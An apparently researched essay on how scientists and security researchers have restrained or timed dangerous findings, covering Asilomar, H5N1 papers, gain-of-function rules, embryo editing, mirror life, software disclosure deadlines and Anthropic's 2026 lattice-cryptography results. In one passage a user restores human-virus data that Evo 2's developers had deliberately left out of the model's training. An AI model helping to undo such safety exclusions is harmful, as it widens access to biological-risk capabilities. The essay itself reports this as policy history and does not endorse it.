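J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, disputes the claim about trust. In *Taking responsibility* he argues that such self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". This is hard to test, since people distrust biotechnology for many other reasons, including the conduct of companies that sell it. But some early evidence supports him. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own ban on the research and then set up a review board mostly of non-scientists.

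Hurlbut's criticism matters because people keep copying the Asilomar model. *Trust in Science*, citing the science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff and colleagues, notes that many see Asilomar as a success, which makes it a powerful precedent. Biologists invoked it when debating whether to edit human embryos, and AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 to agree on their own principles.

Weapons were the most serious omission. David Baltimore, another of the organisers, told the opening session that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. A working group on plasmids had drafted a call for an international treaty to prohibit altered microbes for any military purpose, but the organisers left it out. Cobb, drawing on the historian Susan Wright's study of the tapes, describes participants in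 the hectic final session trying repeatedly to insert a statement that some experiments were too dangerous ever to perform. Berg offered a compromise about experiments that nobody should do with "the type of containment available today", which left open the possibility of doing them once containment improved.

The organisers had some excuse, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development of such weapons and was to take effect a month after the conference. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined it, and in 1980 its members agreed that the ban covered recombinant DNA. But the convention had no verification system, and the Soviet Union was breaking it. Its secret programme, FERMENT, had started before Asilomar, and Cobb writes that the "affable" members of the Soviet delegation were involved.

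A stronger statement would almost certainly not have stopped FERMENT. A government that secretly violated a treaty it had signed was unlikely to defer to a vote by biologists in California, and its scientists were less free to refuse than Berg was. A pact among scientists can work only on people who are free to keep it and whose colleagues would notice if they broke it.

It is less certain how much FERMENT gained from the technique. Cobb writes that Soviet scientists successfully applied recombinant DNA to weapons. But some forty years after Asilomar, Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than artificial ones.

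### What the fiftieth-anniversary meeting concluded

In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. A fifth were younger researchers, and the group also included social scientists, activists, and people from China and the Global South, neither of which was represented in 1975. The participants had many different interests and no single question to settle, so they adopted no common statement and reached no joint verdict on the 1975 model. Instead, they spent three months drafting "entreaties" and published the 27 that at least a tenth of them endorsed.

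One of the entreaties released in 2025 condemned biological weapons, reversing the most criticised choice of 1975, which was not to address them. Yousif Shamoo, a biochemist at Rice University, argued that this had become necessary because states had defied the Biological Weapons Convention in the decades since, according to the university's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025).

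Cobb, who took part, concluded that people need to debate a technology before it is commercialised, because once large financial interests are involved it is too late to restrict much. He also noted that the participants had again failed to discuss some subjects, including experiments that make viruses more dangerous, a subject the organisers had proposed.

Critics outside the meeting rejected the model altogether. Civil society groups, scientists and academics signed an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of any proposals the meeting produced. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported the statement under a headline saying that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves.

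Participants who worked on AI and biology had a recent example of how little one group's caution can achieve. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data for their AI model, which predicts and generates genetic sequences. Rice University reports that within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online.

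## How have biologists dealt with dangerous findings since 2001?

Since 2001 biologists have published nearly every dangerous finding that reached a journal. In 1974 they paused before doing risky experiments, but most of the later disputes began after the work was finished and the paper written. Two campaigns have tried to prevent the work itself. One is against making gene-edited children and has already failed once, and the other is against building mirror bacteria, which nobody is known to be attempting.

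### Mousepox and the editors' statement

In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had altered the mousepox virus, and that the altered virus killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox. If the same kind of change worked in smallpox, someone who obtained that virus might be able to defeat the vaccine.

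The Australian government thought it safer to publish. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, it decided this largely because it worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without considering what it could create. Scientists do overlook such dangers, as the Berkeley physicists did when they published on neptunium in 1940. A published warning helps careful researchers avoid an accident, but it also reaches people who want to cause harm.

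In February 2003 the editors of leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that a journal should have a paper modified or decline to publish it if an editor concluded that its potential harm outweighed its potential benefit to society. Each editor would make this judgment alone, and an author rejected by one journal could try another. The Congressional Research Service (2004) listed scrutiny by publishers as one policy option, alongside mandatory review by the federal agencies that fund research.

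Journals and reviewers "hardly ever" reject papers on safety or security grounds, according to *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation*. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, two kinds of bird flu, and the synthesis of horsepox, all of which ended with a decision to publish. Only a minority of life-science journals have a written policy for assessing papers that raise safety or security concerns. "Hardly ever" is imprecise, and even an exact count of rejections would miss papers that authors toned down or never submitted.

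*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* found that when editors asked for changes, they typically asked authors for more detail about their safety and security precautions. Editors also often printed an accompanying editorial that stressed the scientific value of the work. These additions may reassure readers, but they leave the dangerous information in the paper.

### The bird flu papers of 2011

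In late 2011, the editors had to apply their policy to its hardest case, which involved H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* gives 364 deaths among 615 confirmed cases by February 2013. Nearly all of these people had caught it from poultry, because the virus did not pass easily between humans.

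Two teams with US government funding then produced altered H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sent his to *Nature*. Fouchier described his result at an influenza conference before either paper appeared. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

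Supporters said the research was important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Opponents feared that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory or that the papers would help someone make a weapon. Some experts also doubted that health officials monitored wild viruses well enough to use the findings as an early warning.

The journals' editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish them without the details others would need to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board judged that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The board had no legal power over either journal. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function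 research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says that nobody had previously withheld the results of a publicly funded project after submission because of dual-use risk.

The recommendation lasted about three months. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva, and 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts. In March the board voted unanimously to publish one in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

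The board reversed its position partly because the revised papers gave more detail about how well the viruses spread, which led it to think the work was less dangerous than it had seemed. Kawaoka's virus had not killed the ferrets, and Fouchier's team found that its virus spread less well than seasonal flu. Six members were still unconvinced about one of the papers.

### Why the board could not make redaction work

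The board wanted the details to remain available to health officials and researchers with a legitimate need for them, so somebody had to decide who qualified and send them the missing pages. Ken Berns, a board member, said there was no good international mechanism for doing this and that "no agency was willing to take it on", according to *One Study, Two Paths*.

American rules made the problem worse. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government either leaves basic research open or classifies it. Classification was impractical because the teams had worked in ordinary laboratories and many people already knew the results. The remaining legal tool was export control, which limits the transfer of weapons-related technology to other countries. This was awkward too, because each team had submitted its paper to a journal in another country. The virologist Michael Imperiale, also a board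 member, said in GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that officials had told the board it could not share the details with "only some people and not others". The papers therefore had to be published in full or not at all.

Breit's committee had managed something similar in 1940, when it sent sensitive uranium papers to a short list of physicists. Those physicists mostly worked in one country, and their government was preparing for war. H5N1, by contrast, had infected people in at least 15 countries by 2013. Health officials in many countries were therefore among those with the best claim to the details, and some would have resented an American decision about who could be trusted.

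Redaction would also have come late, because Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment worked. The journals could still have withheld the details, which Bostrom calls a data hazard, but the idea that such an experiment could work, which he calls an idea hazard, was already public.

### A sixty-day pause that lasted a year

Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily in mammals. They also promised not to experiment during that time with live viruses already shown to pass between ferrets. They defended their research as safe and important, but said they wanted time to discuss it.

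The researchers extended the pause well beyond 60 days. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that, after roughly ten months, three leading flu researchers called for work to resume, and that the 39 signatories and one newcomer declared the pause over in January 2013. They argued that some countries had by then met the conditions for restarting and that others were close.

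Like the moratorium of 1974, this pause covered a narrow class of experiments and was announced as temporary. The signatories included the leaders of the two teams that had just done the work, which probably made it easier for others to wait. But the pause came too late to prevent the first two findings, and it did not bind anyone who had not signed.

The year did produce a new rule, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) discussed in draft with flu researchers in December 2012 and the US health department adopted the following February. The department would fund work to make H5N1 more transmissible only if it met seven conditions. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could evolve naturally. He argues that if a virus would never arise in nature, the main way it could cause an outbreak is through a failure of the research itself.

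### From voluntary pause to federal prohibition

By 2014 scientists were too divided to agree on another pause. That year US government laboratories disclosed a series of mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. None involved altered pandemic viruses, but a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group responded by urging limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been measured. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and could be done safely.

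That October, the government paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. These were called "gain-of-function" experiments, though biologists also use that term for many harmless changes to organisms. Agencies could make exceptions only for work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

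The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017, after just over three years, by adopting a review framework. Reviewers from outside the agency that wanted to fund a project would consider whether it might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, whether its benefits justified the risk, and whether the researchers could answer the same question more safely.

The department reviewed only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of the third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but even then, either many of them misunderstood the definition or the framework missed most of the work it was meant to cover. Both are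 plausible, because scientists had to predict what an experiment would produce to know whether the rule applied.

Covid-19 turned this ambiguity into a political fight. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused the NIH of funding gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious-disease institute, denied it. Epstein thinks they were using different definitions: Paul meant any research that made a virus more dangerous, and Fauci meant research that required the special review. Nobody has definitively shown whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or at a market.

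In May 2024 the White House replaced the framework with a broader policy for every federal agency. Epstein objected that it had dropped the condition he valued most, which was meant to stop researchers from inventing pathogens that would otherwise be unlikely ever to cause a pandemic. The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an order that called for the policy to be revised or replaced and suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work.

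Reason (2025) reported that September that the White House had missed its own deadline for the replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, said there was no practical reason for the delay. The U.S. government issued the policy in July 2026. Under earlier rules, the question was whether the benefits of a dangerous experiment justified its risks, but officials now hold that research in the prohibited class should not take place "in any circumstance". An agency can fund a project that might fall into that class only after an independent panel concludes that it does not.

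As of late 2026, the system is still incomplete. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed instructions, and the suspension of May 2025 will last until those instructions and the review panel are in place. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves countries, institutions or people on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials had called for monitoring AI in this field without banning its use in hazardous projects. Some specialists think the new rules already go too far. Infection Control Today (2026) quoted one who asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

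An institution that takes federal life-sciences money must also report its privately funded experiments of this kind. Officials suggest only that editors "could consider" stricter review of such papers, so the position on publication is much as the editors left it in 2003.

### Gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. Most gene therapy alters only the patient's own body, but a mistake in editing an embryo could affect every later generation.

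Scientists tried to set limits on making gene-edited children before anyone had done it. In December 2015 David Baltimore, who had helped to run Asilomar forty years earlier, led the organisers of an international summit in Washington. They said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. They supported laboratory research on embryos in the meantime. They set no end date for the restraint and could not stop anyone who disagreed.

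Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced at the second summit that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, after the girls had been born.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited children. Governments would promise not to permit it for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Berg's committee had addressed its 1974 request mainly to fellow scientists. The 2019 group appealed to governments because one scientist had just shown that a consensus among researchers was not enough to prevent such births.

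Governments never made a joint pledge on gene-edited babies, but 70 countries have laws against creating them, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would produce such children.

The technical objection is now weaker than it was in 2018. CRISPR-Cas9, the tool He Jiankui used, cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos sometimes causes large unintended changes or the loss of a chromosome. A newer method, base editing, can change a single letter of DNA. After two studies used it on early human embryos, the developmental biologist Amander Clark told Hunt that she had considered embryo editing "a non-starter" six years earlier, but that the work had restored the possibility. Other scientists warned that major obstacles remain.

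Investors have noticed the same progress. In June 2025 around 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss new reproductive technology, including ways to engineer people to be smarter and stronger as well as healthier, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Three American start-ups were then considering embryo editing. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported that two have since closed, citing money problems and internal conflict. The third, Preventive, started with $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

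After Manhattan Genomics failed, its co-founder Cathy Tie soon started Origin Genomics, which now tests its editing tools on cells from donated embryos in New York. She told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that if a technology is safe and can help hundreds of millions of people, "it is unethical to not pursue this research". She hopes her data will persuade Congress to lift its ban. Tie was once personally involved with He Jiankui, but says he has no role in the company.

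She has willing customers, including a couple interviewed by NPR whose family carries a mutation that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer. They want biological children without the mutation, so they invested in Origin and gave it three affected embryos. On average, half the embryos of a couple like this do not inherit the mutation, and a clinic can test for those and implant one. This couple found one healthy embryo after several rounds of treatment, but lost the pregnancy.

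Cases like theirs are the best argument for embryo editing, but they also show how narrow the medical need is. Most couples at risk can already have a healthy child by selecting embryos. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) puts lack of medical need first among its reasons for waiting at least ten more years, ahead of unproven safety and unsettled ethical questions.

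In May 2025, three organisations, including a trade group for companies that develop cell and gene therapies, had called for a ten-year moratorium (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). They repeated the call that November in response to the new companies. Established gene-therapy firms give up little by supporting a moratorium, because they treat people who have already been born. They also have a reason to support it, since another scandal could damage their business.

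Even some scientists who think embryo editing may one day be acceptable are uneasy about Origin. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told NPR that the company was giving people false hope, and that a mistake made in haste could set back the whole field. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, suspects that companies like it really want to sell enhancement, which Tie denies. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules, in which case national bans may mostly change where the procedure happens.

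### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists have made mirror-image molecules for decades, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life, and published a 299-page technical report with the warning. Some of them had worked towards creating it. Hunt (2024), in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life*, reported that the scientists had at first doubted that it could be a major danger.

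Their concern starts with the immune system, which recognises bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules and might barely respond to reversed shapes. Viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack a mirror bacterium, and most antibiotics would probably have little effect on it. It would have trouble finding food, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. But if a sturdy version escaped and managed to grow, the scientists could not rule out lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans.

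They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at making mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders say they would not pay for it. Unlike the moratoriums of 1974 and 2012, this halt has no planned end. They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and that making them sooner would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, the international programme that sequenced most human DNA.

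*Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) traces the idea that mirror organisms might resist natural enemies to a 1992 letter in *Science*, whose author urged people who wanted to synthesise life to consider the matter before starting. A group with the necessary expertise first examined the danger in detail three decades later.

Funders responded fairly quickly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not support efforts to create mirror organisms, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that several other American funders had made similar commitments or asked that their synthetic-biology projects avoid enabling such work. Under its July 2026 policy, the U.S. government will not fund research on mirror organisms. This is a change from 2019, when the U.S. National Science Foundation awarded two grants connected with mirror life.

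The organisers also held a long series of meetings, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and one at the US National Academies that September. The most recent large meeting was in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026. In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has backed a precautionary global moratorium. An American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly declared that such organisms "should never be created", according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). None of this has produced a binding international ban.

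One organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has supported many of these discussions. It exists to address the risks of mirror life, and it asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate on the subject, raises the question of who funds the warnings as well as the science. The fund's role is a reason to be careful about treating each new meeting as independent confirmation, though it does not make the biology wrong.

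A sceptic can also object on scientific grounds that scientists should not close off research because of a danger they cannot demonstrate. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, which argues for safeguards, concedes that many of the risks are extrapolations. Scientists would have to make a mirror bacterium to confirm that it would spread through the environment. The objection has had limited force in this case because the organism itself promises hardly any benefit beyond the achievement of making it.

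Scientists disagree more about where to stop research that could lead to a mirror cell. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and drugs made from mirror-image molecules can last longer in the body because enzymes don't break them down easily. But the tools for making larger mirror molecules would also help someone build a mirror cell.

Progress with ordinary cells could also bring mirror life closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where the 2024 technical report's lead author works, assembled a synthetic cell called SpudCell from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The work doesn't directly involve mirror life, but if scientists learn to build a living cell from scratch, they could in theory use the same methods with mirror-image parts. Banning only the last step might come too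 late, but banning the earlier steps would stop a lot of useful research.

### Why mirror life has been easier to give up

| | Gene-edited children | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Any skilled team with access to fertility treatment; one has already done it and at least two US companies are working towards it | None known to be trying; would need a large, coordinated programme |
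| Commercial demand | Families with inherited diseases, and possibly parents who want enhancement | Almost none for the organism, but growing interest in mirror-image drugs |
| Cost of abstaining | High for a few couples who cannot get a healthy embryo | Low at present; higher if limits extend to mirror molecules or synthetic cells |

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" calls for a sacrifice that few people currently have to make. The scientists who gave up the goal of creating mirror bacteria lost something they cared about, and they deserve more credit than the Göttingen physicists, who renounced work that nobody was offering them. But no company is waiting to sell a mirror bacterium, and no patient needs one. The early agreement is therefore weak evidence that restraint would last once someone could make money from mirror bacteria.

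Funders also have more power over mirror life than over work on embryos. Building a mirror cell would be a project the size of the Human Genome Project, and it would be hard to pay for if the main public agencies refused, whereas Preventive raised enough from private investors to start work on embryos. Funders will lose some of this power if better tools, including AI, make a mirror cell cheaper to build. A wealthy donor could then pay for the work, and federal funding rules would not apply.

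The two efforts also differ in how many violations they can withstand. When He Jiankui broke the consensus of 2015, the direct medical risk fell on a few children and their possible descendants. Other scientists could still condemn him, and governments could tighten their laws. There may be no such chance to recover after someone creates mirror life. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who helped make the first cell with a synthetic genome, wrote that once someone can build one mirror cell, it would be "comparatively easy" to engineer many more kinds, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. If the 2024 warning is right about the danger, a single laboratory could cause the harm that everyone else's restraint was meant to prevent.

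## How did computer security settle on disclosure with a deadline?

People who find a serious flaw in software now usually tell its maker privately and set a date, often 90 days away, when they will publish the details whether or not a fix is ready. Security researchers settled on this arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, after bad experiences with both secrecy and immediate publication. It suits flaws that somebody can fix within weeks. In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide how to publish an attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, a flaw that nobody can patch.

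### The cryptographers' bargain of 1981

Cryptographers had tried voluntary restraint earlier, under pressure from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. For a long time, few people outside the agency had studied cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key even if others were listening. The NSA worried that academic papers would help foreign governments build ciphers it could not break.

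In July 1977 NSA employee Joseph Meyer, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE, an engineers' society, that publishing cryptography research might break the rules on exporting weapons technology. Stanford's lawyers doubted that the university could protect its students from prosecution, so at a conference that October Hellman presented two students' papers himself while they stood beside him. The government prosecuted nobody. The following year officials used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose secrecy orders on George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a cipher device, and on the inventors of a voice scrambler in Seattle. They withdrew both orders within months, after an outcry.

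The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would explain any change or delay it wanted. If an author objected, a five-member committee would give advice, but the author could ignore both the agency and the committee. Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

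Some authors sent in their papers, but many did not. The agency asked for changes to only a small share of those it saw. The scheme's weakness was plain by 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from 1977, had designed new ciphers at Xerox, and the company submitted his paper for review. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

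Gregory Breit's uranium committee had no greater legal power in 1940, but journal editors backed it and physicists expected war. The cryptographers of the 1980s had foreign colleagues who were not part of the arrangement, and banks and computer companies increasingly wanted strong ciphers. They also had little reason to wait, because the NSA could delay a paper but nobody was using the delay to make anything safer.

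### From private reports to full disclosure

A software flaw is different because the software's maker can usually fix it. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the early internet, and the US government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found flaws could report them to the centre, which told the vendor (the company or project that maintained the software). In its early years the CERT/CC generally published nothing about a flaw until a fix was ready.

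Vendors had little reason to hurry, because repairs cost money and an unpublished flaw cost them nothing. Some reported flaws went unfixed for months or longer, while intruders who had found the same flaws could keep using them against customers who did not know they were exposed.

In 1993 frustrated administrators and researchers began posting flaws to a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with code that showed how to exploit them, a practice known as full disclosure. Its supporters argued that customers could at least switch off a vulnerable program, and that embarrassment would get vendors to fix flaws when private letters had not. Vendors replied that the posts also armed criminals. In October 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for a series of destructive worms.

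One of Culp's examples was the Code Red worm, which infected more than 350,000 machines in a day that July. Culp could fairly say that published details had helped the worm's author. His opponents could say that the details were not the only problem, since so many customers had not installed the patch Microsoft had issued a month earlier. Any workable rule had to give vendors time to write patches and customers time to install them.

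By then the CERT/CC had moved towards a compromise. From October 2000 it promised to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

### Ninety-two days with a Windows flaw

In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. In an early case, the deadline applied to a Windows flaw that let an ordinary user gain administrator powers.

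- **Day 0, 13 October 2014:** Project Zero reports the flaw to Microsoft.
- **Day 29, 11 November:** Microsoft says it plans a fix for February and asks whether that is a problem. Google answers that the deadline is the same for everyone and will expire on 11 January.
- **Day 59, 11 December:** Microsoft says it now expects to have the fix in January.
- **Day 90, 11 January 2015:** Google publishes the details and working demonstration code.
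- **Day 92, 13 January:** Microsoft releases the fix on its regular monthly date.

The deadline seems to have brought the fix forward by four weeks, since Microsoft's February release day was the 10th. It also left Windows users exposed for two days, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait that long. A Microsoft manager wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

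Google added a short extension the next month. The table gives the rules that Project Zero introduced in 2021, beside those of the CERT/CC.

| | Project Zero | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days | 45 days |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, or 10 if the vendor asks for more time | May publish sooner |
| Fix nearly ready at the deadline | Up to 14 more days | May agree to wait in unusual cases |
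| Time to install the patch | Details follow 30 days after a fix made within the deadline | No set period |

The seven-day limit exists because secrecy protects few people once attackers know about the flaw. Under these rules, Microsoft could have asked for the extension and released its fix on day 92. Project Zero would have withheld the details until day 120, because the days used by an extension count toward the 30 days allowed for installing the patch.

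In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product were affected and when the deadline would expire. It still withheld the technical details. It wanted to alert companies that build the affected code into their own products, since a fix helps their customers only after those companies pass it on.

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

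The best-known evidence comes from a 2010 statistical study by Ashish Arora and colleagues of when vendors released patches, based on records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1 per cent chance each day of releasing a fix, for example, raising that to 2.5 per cent would cut the typical wait from about 69 days to about 27. The study supports deadlines only indirectly, because it estimated the effect of making flaws public, whereas a deadline relies mostly on the threat of doing so.

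Google's Project Zero reported in 2020 that vendors were fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws it sent them within its 90-day policy. In 2021 they took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw, compared with about 80 three years earlier. That year 14 per cent of flaws needed the extension, and only one was still unfixed when it ended. These are Google's own figures, and they mostly describe large companies with staff to handle such reports. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so it can't by itself explain why vendors got faster.

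Still, most of the industry once resisted disclosure deadlines, and the vendors Project Zero deals with now nearly always meet them, though no law requires it. I think this works mainly because a software flaw can be reported to someone who can fix it. Microsoft can change Windows and send the change to its customers. The journal editors who held the bird flu papers in 2011 could not have sent them to anyone able to protect the public from H5N1 within 90 days.

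The secret also has to last only a few months, and few people need to know it. A researcher who waits keeps the credit and can still publish everything. Waiting much longer would be risky because other people and AI models search the same software for flaws. Developers now offer some of these models only to vetted users. Silence also leaves customers exposed while the vendor works on a fix, and the vendor faces embarrassment on a known date if it does not finish.

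### An attack on the mathematics

The CERT/CC's policy recognises that its schedule may not fit a flaw that requires a change to an established standard. Every company that follows the standard then has to change its products, and none can start until somebody decides on a replacement.

Anthropic had an easy case of this kind in the summer of 2026, because the flawed scheme was only a candidate standard and could be withdrawn instead of patched. Its Claude Mythos Preview model helped find an attack on HAWK, a digital-signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering. The company newsletter Qtonic Quantum reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the release with them. Anthropic published on 28 July, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography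 Speculation*.

The findings Anthropic published on 30 November concerned two finished standards. ML-KEM sets up the shared keys for encrypted connections, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. NIST adopted both because a large enough quantum computer could break older systems such as RSA. Most web browsers and the messaging services Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

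Both standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, a public key is a set of equations with small random errors added, and the private key is the set of numbers that nearly solves them. Anyone could solve the equations with school algebra if they had no errors. The errors make the task like finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which seems to be very hard in hundreds of dimensions.

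In an unstructured lattice, every coefficient in the equations is random, which makes the keys large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have smaller keys because they build large blocks of coefficients from short lists, following a fixed pattern, but an attacker might exploit that pattern. According to Ryan, the most practical attacks had until now essentially ignored the pattern.

Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum algorithm that uses the pattern. If the number of blocks, k, stays fixed, its running time is quasi-polynomial in the size of each block, n, which means it grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. To take a simplified example, if an attack took n raised to the power log₂ n steps, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. An attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. Making the blocks bigger therefore adds much less protection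 than cryptographers had believed.

The example leaves out k and the constant factors, which make the real attack infeasible at present. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, estimated how many quantum operations the attack would need against the smallest versions of both standards. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) put the number far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which has 302 digits, even on assumptions that favoured the attacker. Older attacks on the two standards need vastly less computation, but still far more than anyone can perform.

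The design of the standards also happens to help. Both keep n at 256 and increase k for higher security. The attack gains its advantage as n grows, and the computing resources it needs rise very steeply with k.

### Who knew, and when

On 16 November, Anthropic sent its results to several cryptographers who later spoke through the CIRG. It also gave drafts to the US government. Word spread among researchers after a workshop at MIT in the middle of the month, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The public had no definite information for two weeks.

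On Friday 27 November, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Early on Sunday, Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, posted a link to the CIRG's new website. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reported that his post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Some readers took it as a sign that Anthropic had broken something important. Weis replied that the group was independent and that he had not meant to announce anything.

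Then the title leaked. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been told of the work, posted a cryptographic hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that does not reveal the text, but anyone who guesses the exact words can confirm the guess by computing the same fingerprint. Michael DeBono did this with the help of two AI models (Aaronson 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*).

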